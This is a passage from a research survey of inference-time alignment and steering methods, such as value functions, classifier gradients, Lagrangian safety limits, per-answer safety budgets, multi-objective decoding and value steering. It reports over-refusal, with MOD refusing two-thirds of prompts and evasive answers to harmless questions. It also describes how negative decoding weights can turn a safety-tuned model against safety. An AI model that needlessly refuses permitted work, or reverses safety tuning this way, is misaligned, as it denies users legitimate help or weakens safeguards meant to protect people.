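GPT-2 rarely produced text on the requested topic by chance, so there were few good samples to select and most of the improvement came from the gradient. Text with the right sentiment was more common, so selection alone worked as well as the gradient alone and kept the text fluent. Combining the two controlled sentiment far better than either did alone.

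PPLM has to run a backward pass through the language model at every step. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, avoid this by training a small value function directly on hidden states. Their method, RE-Control, borrows from control engineering and treats generation as a system that an outside signal can keep on course. At each token, the system starts with an added vector u of zero and repeats

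u ← u + α × gradient of V(h + u)

where h is the hidden state, V is the value function and α is the step size. It then uses h + u to choose the next token.

The value function is a three-layer network with about 34 million parameters, roughly half a percent of a 7-billion-parameter model. A single step therefore takes little computation, although the 100 steps per token in a later study take about as much as one pass through the language model. Preparing the value function takes more computation. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) notes that Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts to collect the hidden states, answers and rewards for training.

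That later study, *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026), improves the training of the value function. RE-Control learns only from the reward of individual answers, whereas Pref-CTRL also applies the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of answers that people compared. It adds a further term that keeps the value of the model's own answers close to that of preferred answers, to discourage over-optimisation.

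The researchers used 1,000 test prompts from each of two datasets: SHP, which contains questions and answers from Reddit, and HH-RLHF. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 preferred the model's answer to the one that people had preferred:

| Dataset and model | RE-Control (%) | Pref-CTRL (%) | DPO, with retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 53.5 | 53.7 | 56.3 |
| SHP, Hermes-3-8B | 60.9 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
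| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 73.3 | 74.6 | 81.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes-3-8B | 73.1 | 73.6 | 75.8 |

Pref-CTRL scores slightly higher than RE-Control everywhere. In the first row, the difference is two answers out of 1,000, which the paper marks as statistically significant, though that is hard to believe for such a small gap. With a Llama model as the judge, the same gap was 6.7 points, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. On HH-RLHF with Hermes, Pref-CTRL scored 1.5 points higher than best-of-N with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 0.4 points higher with Llama.

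### Gradients of a classifier and of a training loss

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) presents K-Steering, which computes a steering direction from the current hidden state instead of using a fixed vector. The researchers train a small classifier to recognise several styles from a model's hidden states. During generation, the system adjusts the hidden state to raise the classifier's logits for wanted styles and lower those for unwanted ones. The same classifier can be used for any combination of these styles.

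The paper tests K-Steering on six conversational tones and ten styles of debate, using three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. A separate classifier on each model's final layer measured how much steering raised the probability of the target styles. For a single style, K-Steering raised it by 0.17 to 0.56, compared with 0.02 to 0.43 for a common method that uses the average difference between hidden states. For three styles at once, K-Steering raised it by only 0.07 to 0.09. The paper reports that K-Steering beat the average-difference method in every setting, but in its own results for pairs of tones on Mistral-7B, K-Steering scored 0.09 and the average-difference method scored 0.12.

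The classifier used for measurement had the same design as the one used for steering, so both may make the same errors. As a check, an AI judge rated the actual text for the 15 style combinations on which the methods differed most, and it favoured K-Steering in 10. When the researchers steered all layers at once, neither method was clearly better.

*COLD-Steer*, which has no connection with COLD, uses the gradient of a training loss. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *COLD-Steer*, start from about 50 examples of a desired behaviour and ask how one step of fine-tuning on them would change the model's hidden states. They then add an estimate of that change without carrying out the fine-tuning. They offer two ways to compute it:

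- The kernel version averages the gradients of the loss with respect to the hidden states of the examples. The result is the same for every prompt, so it amounts to a fixed vector.
- The finite-difference version computes the gradient for the weights and makes a copy of the model with very slightly altered weights. It runs the prompt through both copies and scales up the difference between their hidden states. The direction therefore depends on the prompt, but the system has to hold a second set of weights in memory.

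Neither version scores the answer during generation, so COLD-Steer sits at the edge of what counts as a run-time objective. The main test asked models to choose between two answers, one of which showed a target behaviour such as refusal or sycophancy. These are average accuracies over seven behaviours:

| Method | Llama-2-7B chat (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 62 | 49 |
| Average-difference vector | 72 | 53 |
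| Trained steering vector | 69 | 57 |
| COLD-Steer, kernel | 63 | 49 |
| COLD-Steer, finite difference | 84 | 93 |

The finite-difference version is impressive at choosing answers but much weaker at writing them. When the Llama chat model wrote freely, steering raised GPT-5 mini's average rating of how well the text showed the target behaviour only from 2.9 to 3.5 out of 10. Sharma and Trivedi attribute the low scores partly to using multiple-choice examples for a writing task. They also steered only the first generated token, to stop the effects from building up.

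The ranking reversed when the goal was to match the distribution of survey answers in different demographic groups. For Black respondents, the kernel version cut the KL divergence from 2.43 to 0.86, while the finite-difference version cut it only to 2.14. Sharma and Trivedi don't know why the ranking reversed.

### Tuning and access

All of these methods need a step size or a threshold, and a good setting for one model or layer can fail on another. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the best step size for K-Steering was 0.7 with a classifier trained on layer 4 and 25 with one trained on layer 27. Steps that were too large quickly made the text incoherent. For their main comparison, Oozeer and colleagues searched for the largest setting that kept the text coherent for each combination of styles, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

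Ashrafi and colleagues found that the average reward peaked at a step size of 0.5 and 100 steps. Going further lowered it, which can happen when the value function is imperfect. GGRO is also sensitive to its settings. On 100 harmful requests, raising the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 increased the share of unsafe answers from 26% to 38%, because the system intervened less often. Lin and Zhang used a threshold of 1.0 for a Qwen model.

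Changing the base model usually requires more work than searching for new settings. Value functions and classifiers that read hidden states only work with the model they were trained on, and MuCoLa's classifiers had to share the language model's embeddings. Steering the hidden state also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can do it only with open-weight models. GGRO needs gradients from the reward model but only next-token probabilities from the base model. Each experiment still paired a base model with a reward model from the same family, though, which avoids mismatched tokens.

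## How are a safety limit and several goals combined?

The methods so far follow a single score, but most assistants have to be both helpful and harmless, and an answer can do well on one and badly on the other. The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted sum:

r − λc

Here r is a reward for helpfulness, c is a cost for harm, and the multiplier λ is the number of units of reward that offset one unit of cost. A designer who sets λ to 5 can't tell from that number alone how harmful the answers will be, because that also depends on the base model, the prompts and the scales of the two scores. It is often more natural to set a limit, such as "the average cost must be at most τ", and then look for the λ that meets it.

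### Finding the price that meets a limit

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies a safety limit to a frozen model. Its method, LARA, maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence while keeping expected cost at or below τ, the same problem that *Safe RLHF* solves by training. For any fixed λ, the best distribution is the tilted distribution for the combined score r − λc, so LARA only has to search for the number λ instead of searching over all possible distributions.

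Suppose that, in the barking-dog example, the reward measures how quickly the advice would stop the noise: 2 for the police, 1.5 for the council and 1 for talking to the neighbour. The costs, for hostility, are still 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the tilted distribution changes with λ as follows:

| λ | Police | Council | Neighbour | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.84 | 1.69 |
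| 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 1.32 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.13 | 0.25 |

Raising λ by a small amount δ multiplies each answer's probability by exp(−δc/β) before rescaling, which moves probability from high-cost answers to low-cost ones. As λ rises, the expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost under the steered distribution, divided by β. A variance is never negative, so raising λ never increases the expected cost. If every answer has the same cost, the variance is zero and λ has no effect.

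This makes binary search possible. Say the limit is 1 and λ must lie between 0 and 3. The midpoint, 1.5, gives an expected cost of 0.94, which is below the limit, so the right λ is lower. The next midpoint, 0.75, gives 1.38, which breaks the limit, so the right λ is higher. Repeated halving leads to a λ of about 1.40. A larger λ would also meet the limit but would give up more reward.

A real system can't list every possible answer, so LARA estimates the expected cost from a sample. The researchers took 2,000 prompts, generated 20 answers to each with the base model and scored every answer. They could reuse these scores for every value of λ. Because users' prompts may differ from these prompts, they recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamples of the data and chose the 97.5th percentile of the results. The resampling took about two minutes.

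### How well the calibrated price works

The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B with a limit of −4 and Qwen-2.5-3B with a limit of 0.8. Calibration gave a λ of 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. The researchers chose a stricter limit for Llama because its answers already had a low average cost. They trained the cost models with the Bradley-Terry objective, which leaves the zero point arbitrary, so a limit of −4 isn't a general standard of safety and only means that the cost model scores the answers as less harmful than Llama's usual ones.

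For Llama, they also tried a range of limits with best-of-20:

| Limit on expected cost | Calibrated λ | Actual expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | none |

Best-of-20 met every achievable limit. The calibrated λ is somewhat higher than necessary, since interpolating between the results suggests that about 0.4 would have met the limit of −4. Because of the coverage limit, even a very large λ lowers the expected cost by only about one point.

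The researchers then compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, using separate reward and cost models to score the answers. For Llama, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness of any run-time method. Its answers were more helpful than those of SafeDPO, a version of DPO that uses safety labels, and about as harmless. Without a penalty for cost, best-of-20 gave much more harmful answers. Raising λ from the calibrated value to 2 made the answers less helpful and barely less harmful. *Safe RLHF*, which retrains the model, had the best trade-off overall.

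The three token-level methods did worse. They made the answers less harmful but also less helpful than the unsteered model's. CD-Q, the value function from Mudgal and colleagues, did better than ARGS and better than PARGS, which is Rashid and colleagues' method of training the scorer on fragments.

A second evaluation, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ranked the methods in roughly the same way, but its ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed with λ. Across methods and settings, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the reward and cost models. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities into a general impression, and they recommend the reward and cost models for measuring the trade-off. Merging the two could plausibly make the judge miss an effect, but that doesn't establish that people would notice one.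 The calibrated λ lowered Llama's expected cost by only 0.63 in the table above, and human ratings would help to show whether people notice the difference.

The theoretical guarantee applies to averages over complete answers. In token-level guidance, the calibrated λ is a reasonable setting without that guarantee. The paper also proves that the estimate of λ approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but the bound is too loose to show that a calibration done in practice is accurate. Even if rewards and costs ranged only from −1 to 1, with β = 1 and λ no higher than 1, the bound on the error in expected cost would be about 345 with 20 answers per prompt.

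An average can also hide rare failures. If 99 answers have a cost of −4.1 and one has a cost of 5.9, the average is −4, so the system still meets its limit.

### A budget for each answer

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit on each answer instead. Its method, InferenceGuard, gives every answer a safety budget, 10 in the experiments, and subtracts cost from it as the text grows. If an answer uses up the budget, it gets a penalty large enough to outweigh any reward. Otherwise, only its helpfulness counts. A fixed weight on cost, by contrast, still favors lower cost when an answer is already safe, which can make that answer less helpful for no benefit.

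In mathematics, "almost surely" means "with probability 1". The proof takes the penalty for going over budget to be infinite, so any chance of an over-budget answer would make the system's expected penalty infinite too. A system with a finite expected penalty therefore stays within budget with probability 1.

This argument assumes that a system with a finite expected penalty exists and that the search has found the best one. It also defines safety by the cost model, so a harmful answer that the cost model misses counts as safe.

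InferenceGuard can only approximate the ideal search. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and extends those, up to a total of 128 tokens. A network with about 0.7 billion parameters uses the hidden state to predict whether the budget will last and how helpful the finished answer will be. If no continuation looks safe, the system can sample a second round, in which it avoids the tokens that the failed continuations had at the same positions.

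Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and on the safety-trained Beaver-7B. They compared it with two versions of best-of-N, one with a fixed penalty on cost and one with InferenceGuard's budget rule.

| Model | Method | Reward | Average cost | Answers within budget (%) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Unsteered | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
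| | Best-of-500, λ = 10 | 5.51 | −1.44 | 54.0 | 145 |
| | Best-of-500, budget | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.7 | 145 |
| | InferenceGuard | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0 | 71 |
| Beaver | Unsteered | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| | Best-of-200, λ = 5 | 6.61 | −3.62 | 85.8 | 58 |
| | Best-of-200, budget | 9.01 | −2.98 | 97.8 | 58 |
| | InferenceGuard | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100 | 39 |

On both models, the fixed penalty gave the lowest average cost in the table, but more answers went over budget than with InferenceGuard. This suggests that a low average cost can coexist with many violations, though the comparison is imperfect because the budget counts cost accumulated over the whole answer. On Beaver, the budget rule accounts for most of the improvement in safety, since best-of-200 reached a safety rate of 97.8% with it. On Alpaca, an ordinary block-by-block search with the budget rule and the same number of continuations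 reached 58.9%, while InferenceGuard without its predictive network reached 88.1%. Most of that gain probably comes from the second round of sampling, which the ordinary search lacks.

The Alpaca result falls well short of "almost surely", because 9% of answers still exceeded the safety limit. The 100% on Beaver is impressive, but the researchers used the same cost model to steer the answers and to check them. They also set λ by hand, at 5 or 10, so the experiment doesn't show how InferenceGuard compares with a calibrated λ.

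A method can achieve a high safety rate without producing useful answers. ARGS, steered by the cost model alone, kept 98.4% of Beaver's answers within budget, but their average reward was 0.01. InferenceGuard can also produce odd text. When it was used with Alpaca, the output for a prompt about how to make people doubt themselves included "there is no way to make someone else feel about themselves". Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety measures, to future work.

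The budget rule needs a method that can compare alternative continuations. Ji and colleagues left the rule out of their tests of ARGS and RE-Control because both generate one token at a time and can't go back. The rule doesn't affect which tokens they choose until the budget runs out, and by then it is too late to change the tokens that used it up.

### One tuned model for each goal

Many goals don't have a natural limit. Users may want different mixtures of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and retraining a model for every mixture would be expensive. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, train one model for each goal and combine their predictions during generation. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), picks the token with the highest value of

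p1^w1 × p2^w2 × p3^w3

where p1, p2 and p3 are the models' probabilities and the weights w1, w2 and w3 add up to 1. This amounts to taking a weighted average of the logits.

The method follows from the tilted distribution. If each model is the ideal solution for its own reward, its probabilities are proportional to p0 × exp(r1/β), p0 × exp(r2/β) and so on. Multiplying them as above gives

p0 × exp((w1 r1 + w2 r2 + w3 r3)/β)

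which is the tilted distribution for the weighted reward, before rescaling. The result holds for complete answers, and MOD, like DeRa, approximates it token by token. Because the weights add up to 1, each of three equally weighted rewards acts at only a third of the strength used in training.

Shi and colleagues tested MOD with versions of Llama-2-7B tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of rewarded soups, a method that averages the tuned models' parameters instead of their predictions. MOD did worse than full retraining at balancing harmlessness and humour.

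Another test combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality:

| Model or weights (coding, safety, quality) | Reasoning (BBH) | School maths (GSM) | Coding | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 49.1 | 33 | 41.7 | 5 |
| Safety model alone | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Quality model alone | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
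| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

The last mixture improved on the coding model in every column, by 7.9% to 33.3% on the three ability tests. It was still worse at maths than either of the larger models. The mixture with nearly equal weights was worse at coding than any of its three components, so a designer can't assume an even mixture will preserve every skill.

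The weights can also be negative, which reverses a goal. Shi and colleagues gave a safety-tuned model a weight of −4 and a helpfulness-tuned model a weight of 5, and the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. Anyone who can run both models can therefore use the safety-tuned one to make the output less safe, without training a harmful model.

MOD has to run every tuned model at each step, and the models must use the same tokenizer. Shi and colleagues also say that the token-by-token approximation may worsen results, and their theory mostly ignores the errors real networks make in approximating an ideal solution.

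### Why equal weights mislead

Equal weights don't give goals equal influence if their scores vary by different amounts. Suppose one network scores three replies about the barking dog for friendliness and another scores them for practicality:

| Reply | Friendliness | Practicality | Plain average | Average after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring them a cake. | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.00 |
| Talk to your neighbour. | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.61 |
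| Call the council. | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.61 |

The friendliness scores have a standard deviation of 4.08 and the practicality scores one of 0.82. At equal weights, friendliness therefore has about five times as much influence, and the cake ranks first despite having the lowest practicality score. Batch normalisation fixes this by subtracting each goal's average score over the candidates and dividing by the standard deviation. Both sets of scores then have the same spread, and talking to the neighbour ranks first.

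The same problem makes values of λ hard to compare. Doubling all of a cost model's scores along with the limit would halve the calibrated λ and leave the answers unchanged. LARA can work with scores on any scale because it fits λ to them, but a λ set by hand may need changing whenever the scorer changes.

Normalisation also has drawbacks. If all candidates are about equally honest, it turns tiny, possibly random differences in their honesty scores into large ones. It also discards the absolute level of each score. When every candidate is harmful, the least harmful one still gets a good normalised score, so the system can't enforce a safety limit with these scores alone.

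### Comparing candidates in pairs

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, combine batch normalisation with a tournament between candidates. Their system builds an answer in steps:

1. A small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, drafts seven candidates for the next step.
2. Three add-ons to a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, trained with DPO for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, score each candidate. Each score is the add-on's implicit reward, averaged over the candidate's tokens.
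3. The system normalises the scores and averages them using the chosen weights.
4. The candidates play five rounds of one-on-one matches, with ratings like those in chess. The match score also takes into account how probable the small model finds each candidate.
5. The system draws the winner at random, favouring candidates with high ratings and high normalised scores.

The expected result of a match is a win probability, Φ(difference in score / combined uncertainty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the combined uncertainty is 1, a lead of 1 point gives an 84% chance of winning and a lead of 3 points gives 99.9%. Increasing a lead from 3 points to 100 therefore barely raises the chance of winning, and adding a constant to every score doesn't affect it.

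Karmakar and colleagues prove that small errors in the scores change the selection probabilities only slightly. Picking the highest-scoring candidate is less stable, since a tiny error can reverse the choice between two nearly tied candidates. But much of this stability comes from the random draw in the last step, which soft best-of-N also has. A candidate that the scorers badly overrate can still win most of its matches.

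In the main experiment, each method answered 120 prompts under seven weightings of the three goals. A larger Qwen model judged the answers. The combined score is the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, which is low if any of them is low.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Unsteered 7B model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
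| Best-of-7 | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

After Swiss-Knife, the model with no steering had the highest combined score, at 0.750. Every other steering method scored lower, which suggests that their default settings suited this test poorly. MOD had the highest safety score but refused 66.6% of prompts. Swiss-Knife refused 27.5%, slightly fewer than the unsteered model. Some of Swiss-Knife's lead may come from the small chat model that wrote its candidates, which the comparison doesn't test on its own.

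The weights had little effect. Swiss-Knife's combined score varied by 0.028 across the seven weightings, while the score of the unsteered model, which doesn't use the weights, varied by 0.030. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 reached with two mixed weightings. Swiss-Knife may therefore be better at improving answers in general than at letting a user choose between goals. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge the weak effect and note that seven weightings are too few to measure it well.

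Removing normalisation lowered the combined score substantially, by 0.217 on half of the prompts. The harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty scores had spreads in the ratio 6.4 to 4.5 to 1, so at equal weights honesty should have had only about 9% of the influence. As expected, honesty fell most, quality fell somewhat less, and safety didn't change significantly. But removing normalisation also let the tournament ratings outweigh the goal scores in the final draw by about 500 to 1. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the unequal spreads.

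The evidence for the tournament itself is weaker. On 125 prompts about harmlessness, the full version cut average toxicity by 47% compared with a simpler tournament that ignored uncertainty. The number of highly toxic answers fell from nine (7.2%) to four (3.2%). Since both versions used a tournament, the comparison doesn't show that a tournament works better than choosing directly by score. Karmakar and colleagues say that some of the reduction may come from evasive answers to harmless questions.

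Shuffling the uncertainty estimates among the candidates gave results about as good as the real estimates did. Setting all the uncertainties to zero gave slightly worse results. The estimates apparently help by making the matches less decisive in general, without identifying which candidates the scorers have misjudged.

All the models in these experiments, including the judge, are Qwen models, so the results may not carry over to other model families. The random draw can also select a mildly harmful step when a refusal would have been right. Karmakar and colleagues suggest removing candidates above a harm threshold before the draw, which would add a safety limit to the weighted goals. Swapping an add-on takes 0.05 milliseconds, but generation slows from 24.5 to 2.13 tokens per second. The researchers recommend the system for cases where goals change too often for retraining and speed matters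 less.

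## Can human values be written as a cost?

Most published run-time objectives score toxicity, sentiment, helpfulness or harmlessness. Almost everyone wants an assistant to be less toxic, so a designer mainly has to decide how much of its other qualities to give up for that. But people can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give values such as tradition, security or achievement. Some want advice that puts family custom first, for example, and others want advice that ignores it. A designer writing a cost for tradition therefore has to decide whose priorities to follow as well as what counts as traditional.

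More of a value isn't always better. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) covers 32 values from four theories and asks models to express each at four strengths, from strongly valuing it to strongly rejecting it. A cost for mild traditionalism would have to penalise distance from a target level in either direction.

### Schwartz's circle

Much of this research uses Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The theory describes values as stable goals that guide people's judgements across situations, without ranking them as good or bad. An early version has ten values and a refined one has 19. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 20, which adds objectivity as a value.

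The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The circle has four broad regions: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. These are some of the opposed pairs in the 20-value version:

| Value | Goal | Opposite value | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction: thought | Freedom to develop one's own ideas | Tradition | Keeping cultural, family or religious customs |
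| Power: dominance | Control over other people | Benevolence: caring | The welfare of people close to oneself |
| Security: personal | Safety in one's immediate surroundings | Universalism: tolerance | Acceptance of people who are different |

The question about the barking dog brings several of these values into conflict. Someone who prioritises personal security would want whatever stops the noise soonest. Someone who prioritises interpersonal conformity, which means not upsetting other people, would want to send a gentle note or do nothing. The cost for hostility in the earlier examples already favoured this kind of conformity, even though it looked neutral.

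*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* reports that, in a sample of 10,000 opening requests to chatbots, 25% of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values.

### Asking for a value and scoring the reply

The easiest way to steer towards a value is to name it in the prompt. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) had a 13-billion-parameter model continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. They chose an uncensored model so that safety training wouldn't interfere. One prompt asked only for a short response, while the other also asked that the response align with a named value. They tested each of the ten values in Schwartz's early list, and a classifier judged whether the value was present before and after the model's reply.

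Each prompt then got a score for each value:

score = gained + kept − lost − 0.5 × never present

The prompt that named benevolence added the value to 418 dialogues, kept it in 361 and removed it from 12. The value never appeared in the other 209, each of which subtracts half a point, so the total is 418 + 361 − 12 − 104.5 = 662.5. The worst possible score was −686.5 and the best was 1,000, which makes the result 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the ten values, naming the value raised the score from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction improved most, from 0.39 to 0.85, and conformity least, from 0.44 to 0.54.

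Abbo and Belpaeme set the four weights by hand and meant gaining a value to count as much as keeping it. The rescaling undoes this. With a little algebra, the final score becomes

(1.5 × gained + 2 × kept) / (1.5 × absent at first + 2 × present at first)

so keeping a value counts a third more than gaining it. The effect on these results is small, but it shows that even a formula with four numbers can do something its designers didn't intend.

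The classifier's accuracy is a bigger concern. It labels a text as supporting a value, opposing it or neutral, and on its own test data it was right only 52% of the time for self-direction and 51% for security. The scores improved for all ten values, so the prompt very probably had a real effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

This method steers the model with a prompt and uses no objective at run time. The classifier could supply an objective by scoring the candidates in best-of-N sampling. Abbo and Belpaeme propose using their overall score as the target for automatic prompt search, which would choose a prompt but not judge individual replies as the model writes them.

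### Do steering vectors follow the circle?

If values are connected, steering towards one should affect the others. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this with activation steering. They built a dataset of about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is meant to be neutral about it. They used 200 of these answer pairs per value to compute a steering vector for each of the 20 values, then compared every vector with every other.

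The circle predicts that the similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between their values. Neighbouring values are 18 degrees apart, so their predicted similarity is 0.95. It is 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers measured how well the actual similarities matched the predicted order, with 1 as a perfect match.

The comparison covers seven methods. Four derive the vector from differences between the hidden states for the two kinds of answer. The other three optimise the vector, or estimate a training step, to make the model prefer the desired answer. The table gives results for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The last column shows how much more often the base version chose the answer that expressed the target value.

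| Method | Based on | Match, base version | Match, chat version | Gain on target value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states without steering | – | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| SAS | hidden states | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA (average difference) | hidden states | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | hidden states | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | hidden states | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | desired answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
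| OPT | desired answers | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | desired answers | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

The hidden-state methods recovered part of the circle, while the others recovered almost none of it. Even the best match, a correlation of 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. The reported p-value, below 10^−13, overstates the certainty because it was calculated as if the 190 pairs of values were independent, although they come from only 20 vectors.

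Some of the match could come from the data, because many arguments in the dataset have several value labels, and values that share examples tend to get similar vectors. When the researchers gave priority to examples with a single label, the correlations fell, but the difference between the two groups of methods remained. It also remained after they paraphrased all the questions and answers.

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that methods fitted to desired answers steer about as well as the others but may rely on shortcuts. That is a fair conclusion for Qwen. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the three fitted methods gained only 6.0 to 7.5 points, while three of the four hidden-state methods gained 17.6 to 19.9. The vectors that matched the circle better on Llama also mostly steered better.

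The researchers then steered towards each value and tested the model on the other 19. To isolate the relationship between two values, they subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average improvement on each target. In these adjusted figures, the hidden-state methods raised compatible values and lowered opposed ones. An opposed value that fell in the adjusted figures can still have risen in absolute terms, but by less than average. The result still suggests that a designer who steers towards social security will probably also get some of its neighbour, tradition.

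This may be less predictable in the models people use. Every method matched the circle less well on the chat version of Qwen than on the base version. Larger models within the same family matched it better. For the average-difference method, the match rose from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion.

None of these methods scores the text during generation, but the pairs of answers could be used to train a run-time objective, such as a reward model for benevolence. A vector could also give a rough score if the system measured how far the hidden state points in its direction. The paper tests neither option.

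### Fitting the answer to the person

The choice of value can also come from the user. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, 959 people from a nationally representative US sample answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. Each person's profile has 19 scores. A score is positive if that value matters more to the person than their values do on average. The researchers picked 152 very different profiles and tested them on scenarios from a set of 1,501, which a language model wrote so that two values conflict in each.

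For each question, another language model rates every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's score for that value and steers towards the two values with the highest products. If a user scores 1.2 for personal security, 0.3 for interpersonal conformity and −0.8 for dominance, and the relevance ratings for the barking dog are 1, 1 and 0.5, the products are 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4, so the system aims for security and conformity.

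As printed, the rule fails when a user cares less than average about every relevant value. The products for those values are all negative, so irrelevant values rank higher with a product of zero.

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and compared prompts, activation steering and fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions added a small set of weights trained with DPO for each value. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile. GPT-4o rated the logic of the answers.

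| Method | Match with profile | Logic (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with demographic details | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Prompt with the full profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Fine-tuning and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

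Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation added almost nothing. Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile, and the combined methods matched the profile best. The combined methods scored lower for logic, but this may partly reflect bias in the judge, because human raters gave the combination of fine-tuning and prompting 3.88.

People noticed a much smaller change in values than the table might suggest. In a study with 51 participants, adding the selected values to the prompt raised the average rating of those values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a scale from 1 to 6. Ratings of other values hardly changed, which suggests that the prompt was precise. However, participants rated even irrelevant values at 3.2, so readers apparently find some trace of most values in most answers. Participants did not rate values in the answers from the two strongest methods.

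Self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, were the hardest to steer the model towards. The researchers suspect that its cautious, prosocial defaults are the reason. A run-time objective would probably have the same difficulty, since the tilted distribution starts from the base model's probabilities.

The study doesn't use a run-time objective, but it contains most of what one would need:

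reward = sum over values of (user's score × relevance × expression in the answer)

Suppose a rater gives "Report the noise to the council" 5 for security, 2 for conformity and 3 for dominance, and gives "Leave a friendly note" 3, 6 and 1. With the products above, reporting the noise gets 1.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 5.4 and leaving a note gets 5.0. For a user whose scores for security and conformity are swapped, reporting gets 2.7 and the note gets 7.7. The same ratings therefore lead to different advice for the two users.

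A learned scorer could replace this formula if it took the user's values into account. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models can do this, using replies that convey a stance from the World Values Survey without mentioning the survey. Recognising the stance in these replies is harder than recognising a value that the text names.

### Expressing a value and acting on it

All of these studies measure what a text expresses or which of two texts a model picks, not whether a decision follows a value. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* explicitly does not try to predict users' choices or agree with their decisions.

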